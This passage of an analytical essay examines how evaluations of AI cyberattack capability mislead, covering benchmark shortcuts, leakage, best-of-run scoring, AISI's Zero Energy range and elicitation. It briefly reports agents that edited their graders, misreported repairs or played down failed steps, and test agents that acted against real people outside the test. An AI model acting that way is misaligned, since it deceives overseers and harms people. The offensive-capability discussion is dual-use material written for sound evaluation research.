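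A hint matters less if a model can produce it itself. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested this by having the model divide each file into sections and assigning a separate agent to each. Claude Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three attempts, although it had missed the flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. GPT-5.4 missed it in all three attempts. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time but had only partial success with flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

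A scaffold can therefore divide up a file, and evaluators needn't treat that as cheating. But people had chosen the files because they knew each contained a flaw. Vidoc Security also doesn't report how many false alarms came from the other sections, and the FreeBSD file had 41 such sections.

Fort's *System Over Model* answered the critics with a simple scanner that examines every file in a program and then reviews its own findings. The scanner was run three times with each of six models on the file containing the FreeBSD flaw. It found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly did not flag the repaired version in 17 of 18. These results were far better than those with the isolated function, and the review stage probably accounts for much of the improvement.

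Fort also ran the scanner on the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. He sorted them by confidence and checked the top 30 to 40 more closely with coding assistants. Some were real, previously unfixed flaws, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. However, Fort does not say where the flaw Mythos had found would have ranked on such a list. If it had come 200th, he would not have checked it. The blog clearbluejar reports a similar problem from its own trial of the scanner, in which an additional check cut the false alarms from 30 to five.

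AISLE and its critics are partly talking about different tasks. The original test shows that cheap models can recognise a fairly simple flaw once something has narrowed the search to one function. This is relevant to risk because attackers routinely compare a patch with the old code, which leads them to the right function. But the test is not evidence that a cheap model could search an operating system unaided, and Fort called his results an "upper bound" on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

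Finding previously unknown flaws in live software is better evidence, because nobody can select the relevant code in advance. AISLE reports finding six of the ten flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, that were awaiting publication in August. This shows what AISLE's whole system can do, including the people who run it, rather than what a small model can do alone. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc Security all sell security products, so each has a commercial interest in its own conclusion.

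### Leaked solutions

A model may also do well because it saw the answer during training. Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing how often each model reproduced flaws made public before and after its training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.5% of the later ones. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% and 5.6%.

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the team concludes that leakage had little effect. That is reasonable for Claude, but the evidence for GPT-4.1 is weak because it reproduced only eight of the 142 later flaws. With so few successes, the comparison could easily miss a real effect of a few percentage points. Shi and colleagues got a similar result. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about equally often on earlier and later flaws, while GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, a drop that was also not statistically significant.

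This check stops working as a benchmark ages. The newest flaw in CyberGym became public in April 2025, and the training data for Opus 4.5 already extended to May 2025. For newer models, the original set probably contains no flaws later than their training data. The high scores of 2026 therefore can't be checked for leakage in this way, as the low scores of 2025 could. Leakage is still unlikely to explain most of the rise, because stronger models have also found many previously unreported flaws.

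A model can look up an answer as well as remember it. Eleven of the 15 flaws in the one-day study became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and GPT-4 exploited nine of those 11. But Fang and colleagues also let it search the web, so it could have found someone else's explanation. A real attacker could also search the web, so this is a problem only for readers who want to know what the model can work out for itself.

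Practice on similar tasks can raise a model's score even if it has never seen the test cases. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model partly on flaws from the two collections that supplied CyberGym's cases, and its CyberGym score rose from 29.6% to 58.1%. Even if the training examples included none of the test cases, the model had practised the same kind of task, so its ability to carry out other parts of an attack probably improved much less.

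### Shortcuts

Some agents succeed by a route that exists only because of a mistake in the test. Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of Google's hard tasks, and a configuration error in AISI's Zero Energy range let models reach internal systems directly.

The effect on the score depends on where the mistake is. If an agent edits the program that grades it, its success is no evidence that it can attack the target, although the editing is a worrying sign about how the model behaves. Shi and colleagues prevented this by locking the test files and checking results outside the agent's control. They needed these safeguards because some agents claimed to have repaired a flaw without checking, or stressed the steps that worked and played down those that failed.

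The case is less clear if the mistake is in the target itself. Real networks are full of configuration errors, and an intruder who uses one has still broken in, so the result is valid evidence that the model can find and use an unplanned weakness. But the test no longer measures the harder skill its designers intended, and the score overstates how well the model would do against networks without that weakness.

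Faulty tasks can lower scores too. depthfirst found that some apparent failures on CyberGym occurred because the description did not match the flaw or the agent had triggered a different flaw. It concludes that the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may mean very little. CyberGym removes one source of false successes by requiring that the agent's input crash the old version of the program but not the repaired one.

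### Reporting the best run

Evaluators often count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, as Google did in its tests of Gemini 3 Pro. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt on every task would solve about 96% of tasks if given 30 attempts at each.

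*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) objects that Anthropic allowed Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 30 attempts at some capture-the-flag challenges without reporting the cost. The paper comes from Alias Robotics, which makes a competing system, but the missing costs do make the results harder to interpret.

The 87% success rate in the one-day study also counts a flaw as solved if any run succeeded. Fang and colleagues ran GPT-4 five times on each flaw, and only 40% of the individual runs succeeded. If each run had an independent 40% chance of success on every flaw, five runs would have solved 92% of the flaws, close to the actual 87%. Retries helped much more here than in Shi's benchmark, possibly because GPT-4 already knew what the flaw was, so many of its failures were slips in carrying out a sound plan. An agent that has misunderstood the code is more likely to repeat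 its mistake.

Combining results from different models has a similar effect. The best single model in Wang and colleagues' main comparison reproduced 17.9% of CyberGym's flaws, while the eleven models together reproduced 27.2%, counting every flaw that at least one of them reproduced. The higher figure is a fair estimate for an attacker who uses all eleven, but too high for one who uses a single model.

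Evaluators can also choose the best setup after seeing the results. Yang and colleagues tested several ways of handling long tasks that filled their model's working memory. The same model scored 45.6% when it dropped old material and 58.1% when it summarised that material at the right moment.

Scoring a model by its best run makes sense if a real attacker could also retry easily, avoid detection and recognise success. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but someone searching code for flaws has to check each finding, and repeated runs produce more of them. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the number and severity of findings varied by up to 30% between runs on the same code, so the run with the most findings may just be the one with the most false alarms.

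Such a score is much more informative when reported with the number of attempts and their cost. A run in Fang and colleagues' study cost $3.52 on average, so five runs at one flaw cost about $18. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one flaw, presumably in 75 runs. If those runs cost about the same, that one success cost around $260.

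## Do results hold as tests come closer to real networks?

Evaluators can avoid many of these problems by giving a model a whole network and no hints about where to look. Such a network still differs from a live one, and evaluators have removed the differences only a few at a time. Scores have tended to fall when a test became more realistic, but newer models have then matched the earlier scores within months. This matters because scores would be poor evidence about real attacks if models succeeded only in artificial tests.

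### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's ranges are networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts arranged so that each step of an attack leads to the next. AISI explains that the attack starts after the intruder has gained access to the network. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped create the ranges, and its page *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes a note from AISI thanking it for designing and building them.

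The Last Ones is a cyber range with 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The range has no active defenders, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off alerts. It is also guaranteed to be solvable, which a real intruder can't count on.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Most of that difference came from the three runs in which Mythos Preview finished the range. Its other seven runs must have averaged about 18 steps, so the newer model sometimes finished the attack, but in a typical run it was only slightly better than Opus 4.6 at getting through the middle.

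*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six within about a month is weak evidence of improvement because there were so few attempts. If the two versions were equally capable, each with about a 50% chance of success per attempt, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time.

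The results on Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, are more convincing. No earlier model had completed it, and the later version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had warned that the April version's failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck before reaching any. Any test built as a single chain has this weakness, since a model that gets stuck early is never tested on the later steps. The later version's successes show that a model can get through the industrial part, but not how often it would succeed if it started there.

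AISI said in April that it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, and that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models. It planned ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection (software that watches each machine for hostile behaviour) and real-time incident response.

### A hardened network with no planted route

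Zero Energy, the range AISI reported on in December 2026, implements part of that plan. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has three separate sections, for office work, management and research, each with its own accounts and administrators. According to Help Net Security, administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run endpoint protection. SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security design.

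The model starts on a Linux machine with network access but no login details. It has to recover the scrambled form of the password of the research section's main administrator. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this objective.

The biggest change from The Last Ones is that the designers did not build in a route for the model to find. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete path to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, so the designers had some reason to think none existed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the outcome for three OpenAI models.

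| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Mathur reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Counting that run as a failure would make little difference.

News reports about the test usually gave a time of about five hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, for instance, says GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. That was the model's fastest run, which cost about $50 according to Engadget. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

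The models had to do something closer to research than to following a known method. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges, perhaps partly because those ranges did not require it. A model can often exploit a planted weakness once it recognises it. But GPT-5.6 Sol needed the same kind of problem-solving on Zero Energy and failed every time, so the newer models probably have an ability that it lacks.

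### What the simulation left out

AISI published an unusually long list of the test's limitations. Some made the range easier than a real network and others made it harder, so their net effect is unclear.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the model's task |
|---|---|
| A router error opened a way to internal systems | Easier |
| No security team and no automated incident response | Easier |
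| Some built-in Windows protections switched off | Easier |
| Security updates from before September 2026 | Easier than on a fully updated network |
| The goal was one administrator's password hash | Easier than completing a theft or extortion |
| The models' own cyber safeguards switched off | Easier than with the public versions |
| No internet access | Harder |
| No human help, and limits on scaffold and budget | Harder |
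| No real users and no accumulation of old systems | Probably harder |
| A small network with no cloud services | Unclear |

The router error is the biggest obstacle to judging whether the hardened design works. The router should have kept the model's starting machine apart from the internal network, but the model could make its connections look as if they came from inside. It could then reach protected services, including the servers that control accounts, without first taking over any of the company's outward-facing machines. AISI calls this "assumed compromise". Its checks before the test had missed the error.

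So the successes don't show that the models can get into such a network from outside. They also don't show whether the network the NCSC reviewed would have withstood the attacks, because the error made the network the models attacked different from it. The error alone was not enough to reach the goal, however. The models still had no passwords, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, presumably with the same faulty router. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and test models starting both outside and inside the network, which should show how much of the result depended on the error.

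Some real attackers start inside the network. In a tenth of Mandiant's cases, the intruder took over a foothold that another group had already established. The error mostly provided a realistic starting point for a test of that kind of attack, but it removed one of the hard steps from a test of the whole attack chain.

The Windows protections that AISI turned off include Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the operating system. These protections didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines, which is how AISI had built the range. Attackers often use stolen login secrets to move between machines, so turning off Credential Guard probably helped the models. How much it helped depends on the routes they took, and a company that doesn't use Credential Guard would be no harder to attack this way than the range was.

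The age of the security updates matters less than it may seem. The updates were more than two months old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Verizon's median time to a full fix was 43 days, so running a network two months behind is careless but ordinary.

The test network also had no cloud services, which limits what the result shows about real networks. AISI says that a network entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today, because most organisations rely on outside providers to manage logins and on security tools that run in the cloud. An intruder in such an organisation would face different systems with different weaknesses, so the cloud could make an attack easier or harder.

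The models' safeguards were off, so the test is a poor guide to what a criminal could do with OpenAI's public service. It is a better guide to what a criminal could do with an equally capable open-weight model, which users can run and modify themselves. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber skills during 2027, so this limitation may matter much less within about a year.

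Evaluators can't always choose the most realistic test conditions. AISI had earlier given its test agents internet access because attackers have it. In a small number of runs, agents took sustained action against real people outside the test. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most testing around the start of October with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then ran Zero Energy with the internet off. This was prudent, but it meant the models couldn't use the documentation, published research and ready-made tools that any real attacker could download.

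### Twelve runs on one network

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on Zero Energy, which shows that it is reliable there but not that it is nearly certain to succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 12 successes in a row is *p*¹². That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.78, so the data support a success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the same calculation gives 76%.

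Both figures apply only to this network under these conditions. A company needs to know how success varies between networks to judge whether the model could break into its own, and repeating the test on Zero Energy can't measure that variation.

In the extreme case, a model either always beats a given network or never does, so the 12 runs contain no more information about other networks than one run would. Even if AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all company networks, one success would support only the conclusion that the model beats at least 5% of them, at the same level of confidence. The same number of runs spread across 12 randomly picked networks, with a success on each, would support an average success rate of at least 78%.

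Real cases are probably less extreme. Suppose an evaluator tests *k* randomly chosen networks and runs the model *m* times on each. The variance of the average score, which measures how far it is likely to be from the true average, is

variance = τ² / *k* + σ² / (*k* × *m*)

Here τ² is the variance of the success rate between networks, and σ² is the average variance between runs on the same network. Adding networks shrinks both terms, but adding runs on the same networks shrinks only the σ² term.

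Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on half of all networks and a 10% chance on the other half, so its true average is 50%. An evaluator who runs it 12 times on one network will typically miss that average by about 41 percentage points, because the score will be near 90% or 10%. Running it once on each of 12 networks reduces the typical error to about 14 points.

A model that beats a hard network should also beat easier ones, to the extent that networks are hard in the same ways. This makes it reasonable to test Zero Energy many times, since it was meant to be hard and the NCSC has noted that it may be more secure than many live networks. But networks can be hard in different ways. A model that easily handles two of an old factory system, a cloud service and a hardened Windows network may still fail on the third.

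The practical obstacle to testing on more networks is the work of building them. The computation for 12 runs costs little, at a median of $168 a run, but Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. Building twelve such networks would be a very large project for one institute. Modifying copies of the same range, for example by changing the layout, software or defences, would take less work, but the copies would still reflect many of the original designers' habits and mistakes.

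### Many real products instead of one network

Irregular, the testing company behind CyScenarioBench, has taken the opposite approach in a test called FrontierCyber. Models try to find zero-day vulnerabilities, which nobody planted, in a wide range of real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the models AISI tested on Zero Energy.

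| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs | 0% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

AISI and Irregular both find that GPT-6 Astra is a much stronger attacker than the older model, but their results differ in how large the gap looks. On Zero Energy, the older model appears unable to succeed and GPT-6 Astra appears to succeed reliably, while on Irregular's tests both models succeed some of the time and fail much of the time. This difference is to be expected, because AISI tested a single target and Irregular tested many. A model tends to either succeed or fail consistently against a single network, so a modest improvement in ability can raise its score from zero to the maximum.

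The comparison is inexact because FrontierCyber requires finding new flaws in products, while AISI's test required taking control of a network, where weak settings or poorly protected passwords may be enough. AISI and Irregular may also have given the models different tools and budgets. Even so, a reader who knew only the Zero Energy result would probably expect GPT-6 Astra to do better than 39% on Irregular's Hard tasks, and would be surprised that it solved nothing in the Elite tier.

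Irregular's difficulty labels also cast some doubt on a single scale. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose slightly from each of the lower tiers to the next. Some of this may be chance, but the labels clearly did not predict very well how difficult tasks would be for these models, and there is no obvious reason to expect better predictions about whole networks.

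Irregular also gave the models 22 short, well-defined tasks in network attack, exploitation and evasion, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them (91%) at least once. The same model solved 59% of the scenarios that require a sequence of steps and less than half of the Medium and Hard challenges on real products. The 91% counts any success in repeated attempts, which exaggerates the drop, but the order is still what critics of isolated tasks would predict.

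Failures on real products are harder to interpret than failures on planted vulnerabilities, where the evaluator knows there was a flaw to find. A real product may have no flaw, or only one so obscure that no attacker would find it in a reasonable time. The zero on the Elite tier could therefore reflect the limits of the models or the quality of the products. Scores on real products also have no natural maximum, so 39% does not mean that the model is 39% of the way to complete ability.

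### Would a security team have been in time?

Zero Energy's endpoint protection could block or record hostile activity, but nobody was there to act on a warning. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. According to Diario TI, he also warned that detecting such an attack helps only if defenders react in time.

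We can estimate roughly how fast defenders would need to be from the length of the runs. Suppose an attack sets off an alert when it begins, and the defenders are equally likely to shut the intruder out in each hour the intruder is still inside. If they take *T* hours on average, the chance that the intruder is still inside after *t* hours is *e*^(−*t*/*T*). The table shows this chance at the two models' median times. The response times are illustrative, though Capita's target was one hour and its actual response took 58 hours.

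| Average response time | GPT-6.2 Astra still inside at 15.4 hours | GPT-6 Astra still inside at 42.6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 24 hours | 53% | 17% |
| 58 hours | 77% | 48% |

The two models were equally successful on the undefended range, but the faster one would succeed about three times as often against a team that needs a day to respond. Speed therefore matters a good deal in a real attack, and a count of successful runs doesn't measure it.

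This model is crude because a careful intruder may set off no alert for days, and a blocked one may come back another way. The AI models also weren't told to stay hidden, so an attacker who asked for stealth might get a quieter attack, but probably a slower one. In 2025, *PACEbench* reported that none of the seven models it tested could get past its defended targets. Those models are now far behind the leading ones, and the defences were automatic, so the result doesn't settle how GPT-6.2 Astra would perform against human defenders.

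Exercises with human attackers give some idea of what security teams do in practice. CISA's red teams, which break into organisations with permission, gained domain-level control at two operators of critical infrastructure. That is about as much control as the models had to gain in Zero Energy. One operator's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, while the other's detected nothing, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

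Two organisations are far too few to estimate how often defenders notice an attack, and expert red teams are probably quieter than a model that tries many things at once. But the exercise shows that a range without a security team can plausibly represent some important targets. It represents others badly, so an evaluator who wants to cover both needs to run the same attack with and without a team that responds. AISI's plans from April included real-time incident response, which Zero Energy did not yet have.

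### Live systems

Evaluators can also test models on systems that people use, rather than on simulations or individual products. Systems in use have the clutter that a purpose-built range lacks, and the test designers don't control which weaknesses exist.

AISI has an example that also partly makes up for the lack of cloud services in Zero Energy. It used several frontier models to look for attacks on a cloud system shared by many users. One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data and running programs without the victims doing anything. The attack depended on a misconfiguration and chained five steps. AISI says its engineers could follow the path but found it unintuitive, and that a routine review would probably not have uncovered it.

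The search cost less than £150 in tokens for the model that succeeded, and under £1,000 for the whole project. The result supports the view that the skills models show on ranges carry over to real configurations, since nobody had arranged the steps for them to find. But it is a single case, and AISI had good reason to publish it because it worked. The attack also started from an ordinary user's account, so it doesn't show that an outsider could have got in.

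*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of the two on a live network. The researchers tested ten professionals, six existing AI agents and their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, on a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS divides the work among several agents and checks findings before submitting them.

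ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It reported nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid, so about two of its 11 reports were wrong. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional. Existing scaffolds did worse than most of the professionals. An evaluator who had tested only those scaffolds would have concluded that AI was well behind professionals on this network.

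A typical benchmark would be unlikely to reveal the agents' weaknesses. They raised more false alarms than the professionals and had trouble with programs that must be used through a graphical interface. Puzzles and ranges that run entirely through typed commands never test the ability to use such programs. The agents had the advantage of searching large numbers of machines systematically and pursuing several leads at once, which helps much more on a network of 8,000 machines than on a small range.

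The trial measured how well participants found and demonstrated weaknesses, not whether they could complete an intrusion. The university had agreed to the trial, so its staff had no reason to treat participants as they would treat a criminal. Like AISI's test, the trial covered one network. Universities tend to have many old and loosely managed machines, which probably suits an attacker that can check them all, so the participants might rank differently at a bank. The models behind ARTEMIS are now well out of date, so the result is more useful as evidence that skills carry over to live networks than as a measure of what current models can do.

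The British government has begun to collect its own evidence from the defenders' side. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the science department (DSIT) and the NCSC, describes work to test frontier models in government cyber defence, led by the two bodies' joint Government Cyber Coordination Centre. DSIT and the NCSC explain that evaluations in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of how models behave in the real world.

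Unlike a range, a trial of this kind can show whether the weaknesses a model reports on real government systems exist and are worth fixing, because the people who run the systems can check each one. But defenders have permission to test the systems, and they can give a model access and inside knowledge that an attacker would first have to steal. Even if a model finds many real weaknesses under those conditions, an attacker would still need to reach them from outside and exploit them before being removed from the network.

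## When do evaluations understate the risk?

An attacker who fails to break into one network can usually try another. An average success rate over many networks doesn't reflect this, so it can make a model look less useful to criminals than it is.

### Attackers choose easy cases too

Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told company leaders in an open letter in April 2026, "Attackers go where defences are weakest" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*). The ARTEX attacks later that year fit this description, because the attackers relied on default passwords and badly configured systems, which they could look for across the whole internet.

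A model's average success rate is the wrong measure for crime of this kind, because the attacker only has to find networks that are weak enough. It is a fairer measure when the victim is fixed. A spy who wants one company's designs has to break into that company or one of its suppliers, however good their defences are, so the model's average success rate on similar networks is a reasonable estimate of the spy's chances. GTG-1002 falls between these two cases, since its operators picked about 30 organisations and got into a handful.

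An attacker who tries many targets is more likely to break into at least one, just as retrying a task makes at least one success more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 2% chance of breaking into any one target and that the attempts are independent. Across 200 targets, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, and the attacker can expect about four break-ins. A test that reported only the 2% would understate this risk.

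The result depends on the attempts being independent, but differences between targets do not weaken it. If attacks always succeed against four of the 200 networks and never against the other 196, the average success rate is still 2%, and an attacker who tries them all is certain to succeed.

Shared defences make it less likely that an attacker who tries many targets will break into at least one. Suppose all 200 organisations use the same product, and there is a 2% chance that the attacker has a method that defeats it. The attacker then gets into all of them or none, so the chance of at least one break-in is only 2%. The expected number of victims is still four, but the harm comes in rare, very large waves. The extortion campaign through a single flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite was one such wave. If the method instead has a 10% chance of working at all, and then works on a fifth of the targets,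 the average success rate is still 2%, but the chance of at least one break-in is about 10%.

The 2% already allows for attempts that a victim stops, so detection by one victim matters less. But an attempt can also expose the whole campaign. An AI provider may close the attacker's account, or defenders may share technical traces that let other organisations block the attack. In a long campaign, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and each failure has a chance *d* of ending the campaign, the chance of a break-in before the campaign is ended is close to *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*). The table gives the figures for 200 targets.

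| Chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign | Chance of at least one break-in |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 10% | 17% |

Even a small risk of exposure makes a big difference, though an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately has no account to lose.

A human attacker with the same 2% chance and the patience for 200 attempts would almost certainly get in somewhere too, so the 98% alone doesn't show how much risk a model adds. That depends on how many more attempts the model makes affordable. At $168 each, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 200 attempts would cost about $34,000, or $8,400 for each of the four expected break-ins. This estimate is rough, because failed attempts might run for longer than successful ones, while weak networks should take less work than Zero Energy. But it suggests that the cost of computation would not deter a well-funded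 criminal group.

### Ordinary break-ins are often easier than the tests

Many cyber benchmarks reward difficult exploitation, but attackers often succeed without it. Stolen or abused credentials play a part in 39% of the breaches Verizon studied, and many of the flaws that attackers use are years old. A model that fails a hard benchmark can therefore still be dangerous.

The ARTEX attacks are good evidence that evaluations can understate the risk. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and the cheap DeepSeek models that the FBI found on ARTEX users' systems would very probably have failed as well. Attackers still broke into real organisations with such tools. A score of zero on a range like Zero Energy is therefore almost no evidence of whether a model can help with ordinary crime.

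Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, made a similar point about the overall threat in November 2026. He expected a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. He attributed this to old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale, not to new methods of attack.

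The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, applies this reasoning to AISI's results. Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, and judged it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds that he particularly meant organisations that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for basic security, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. He also thought defenders could probably detect such attacks.

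This is an expert judgement rather than a measurement, but Haigh based it partly on the security practices that the NCSC commonly encounters, so it deserves more weight than a guess from the test alone. He did not say how large the proportion might be, though even a small one would matter for opportunistic crime. If a model can break into 1% of networks, an attacker who tries 200 at random has an 87% chance of getting into at least one.

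The Zero Energy result does not fully support conclusions about weaker networks, because a router error let the models reach internal systems directly, and a company with poor internal security might still have few openings to the internet. This is less of a problem for the NCSC's judgement because the ARTEX attacks show that AI agents can get into poorly maintained systems from outside. There also seem to be many such systems. ITPro reports that the NCSC's Early Warning service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises in the year to August 2026, more than four times the number of attacks reported to the agency.

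Attacks may have risen sharply since then. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in early December that there had been more attacks in November than in the previous six months, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. At the NCSC's earlier rate of about 150 reports a month, that would mean more than 900 in November. But Burnham did not say what he was counting, and a rise in reports could come from better detection or a few large campaigns, with or without AI.

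### What evaluators fail to draw out

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by improving its prompts, tools or scaffold. If evaluators do this badly, the score understates what a more skilful user could do with the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside groups have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater cyber capabilities than pre-release tests had found.

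*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives two examples. Meta originally reported success rates on its CyberSecEval 2 benchmark of 5% for one kind of memory flaw and 24% for a more advanced kind. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, raised these to 100% and 76% with fairly simple changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles, researchers raised GPT-4o's success rate from 40% to 92% in five weeks.

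Petrov and Volkov chose these examples because the scores rose, so the examples do not show how often tests understate AI ability by this much. But the two researchers, who work at the AI safety group Palisade Research, also tried a more systematic approach. In March 2025 they invited outside teams to enter AI agents in two hacking contests against human teams, and Palisade entered its own agents too.

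| Agent | First contest (20 tasks) | Second contest (62 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI, from an outside company | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade's version of Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 2 |
| Palisade's Aider | did not enter | 3 |

Petrov and Volkov used preliminary tests to set the difficulty of the first contest so that their own agent, React&Plan, would solve about half the tasks. It solved 14, and four of the seven agents solved 19, so the tests had underestimated even React&Plan.

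The second contest shows more clearly how a score can depend on the scaffold. An evaluator with only Palisade's agents would have reported that AI could solve at most 5 of 62 tasks (8%), but an outside agent solved 20 (32%). Palisade's agents did worse mainly because Palisade had not designed its software to interact with other machines, which about two-thirds of the tasks required. A week earlier, when every task could run locally, the same Palisade agent had tied for the most tasks solved.

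The gap may not come entirely from the scaffold, because the agents may have used different models. Picking the best of several entries also raises the score, just as picking the best of several runs does. That is reasonable for estimating a ceiling, but even the winning entry may have been well below it. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build offensive AI, and none accepted, although the team behind CAI, also a start-up, entered uninvited.

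Better elicitation doesn't make a test more representative, however, because it doesn't change the mix of tasks. The first contest consisted entirely of cryptography and reverse engineering puzzles, so a higher score on it is only a better estimate of how well a model solves such puzzles.

### Small budgets

An evaluator can also hold a model back by limiting how much it may read and write. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI gave every model a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task, to keep results comparable over time. AISI estimated how long a human expert would need for each self-contained task in its suite, then worked out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

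AISI acknowledges that this setup understates what models can do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks under the limit, and on the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit.

The 2.5-million-token limit is low for a serious attack. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. The limit would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through and made the model look incapable of something it did in all 12 attempts. The run cost only $168, so an attacker could easily afford to exceed the limit.

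A fixed token limit can also understate how quickly models are improving. AISI finds that newer models gain the most from extra tokens, so the same limit hides more of their ability than of older models'. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The rate may have been faster without the limit, but AISI couldn't measure this with its test suite, because the longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even under the limit, so these results don't show how it would do on a week-long task.

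AISI's approach is sound for comparing models under equal conditions, but it is a mistake to treat "16 minutes" as the most the model could do for an attacker.

### RAND's two studies

Reassuring results can go out of date quickly, as work by RAND, an American research organisation, shows. In its first study, people with and without technical backgrounds attempted capture-the-flag tasks with help from chatbots running the leading models of August 2025. They had eight hours for the harder tasks and almost never solved them. RAND found no statistically significant uplift from AI.

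Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same tasks to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every task in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge and stepped in only when a program stopped responding.

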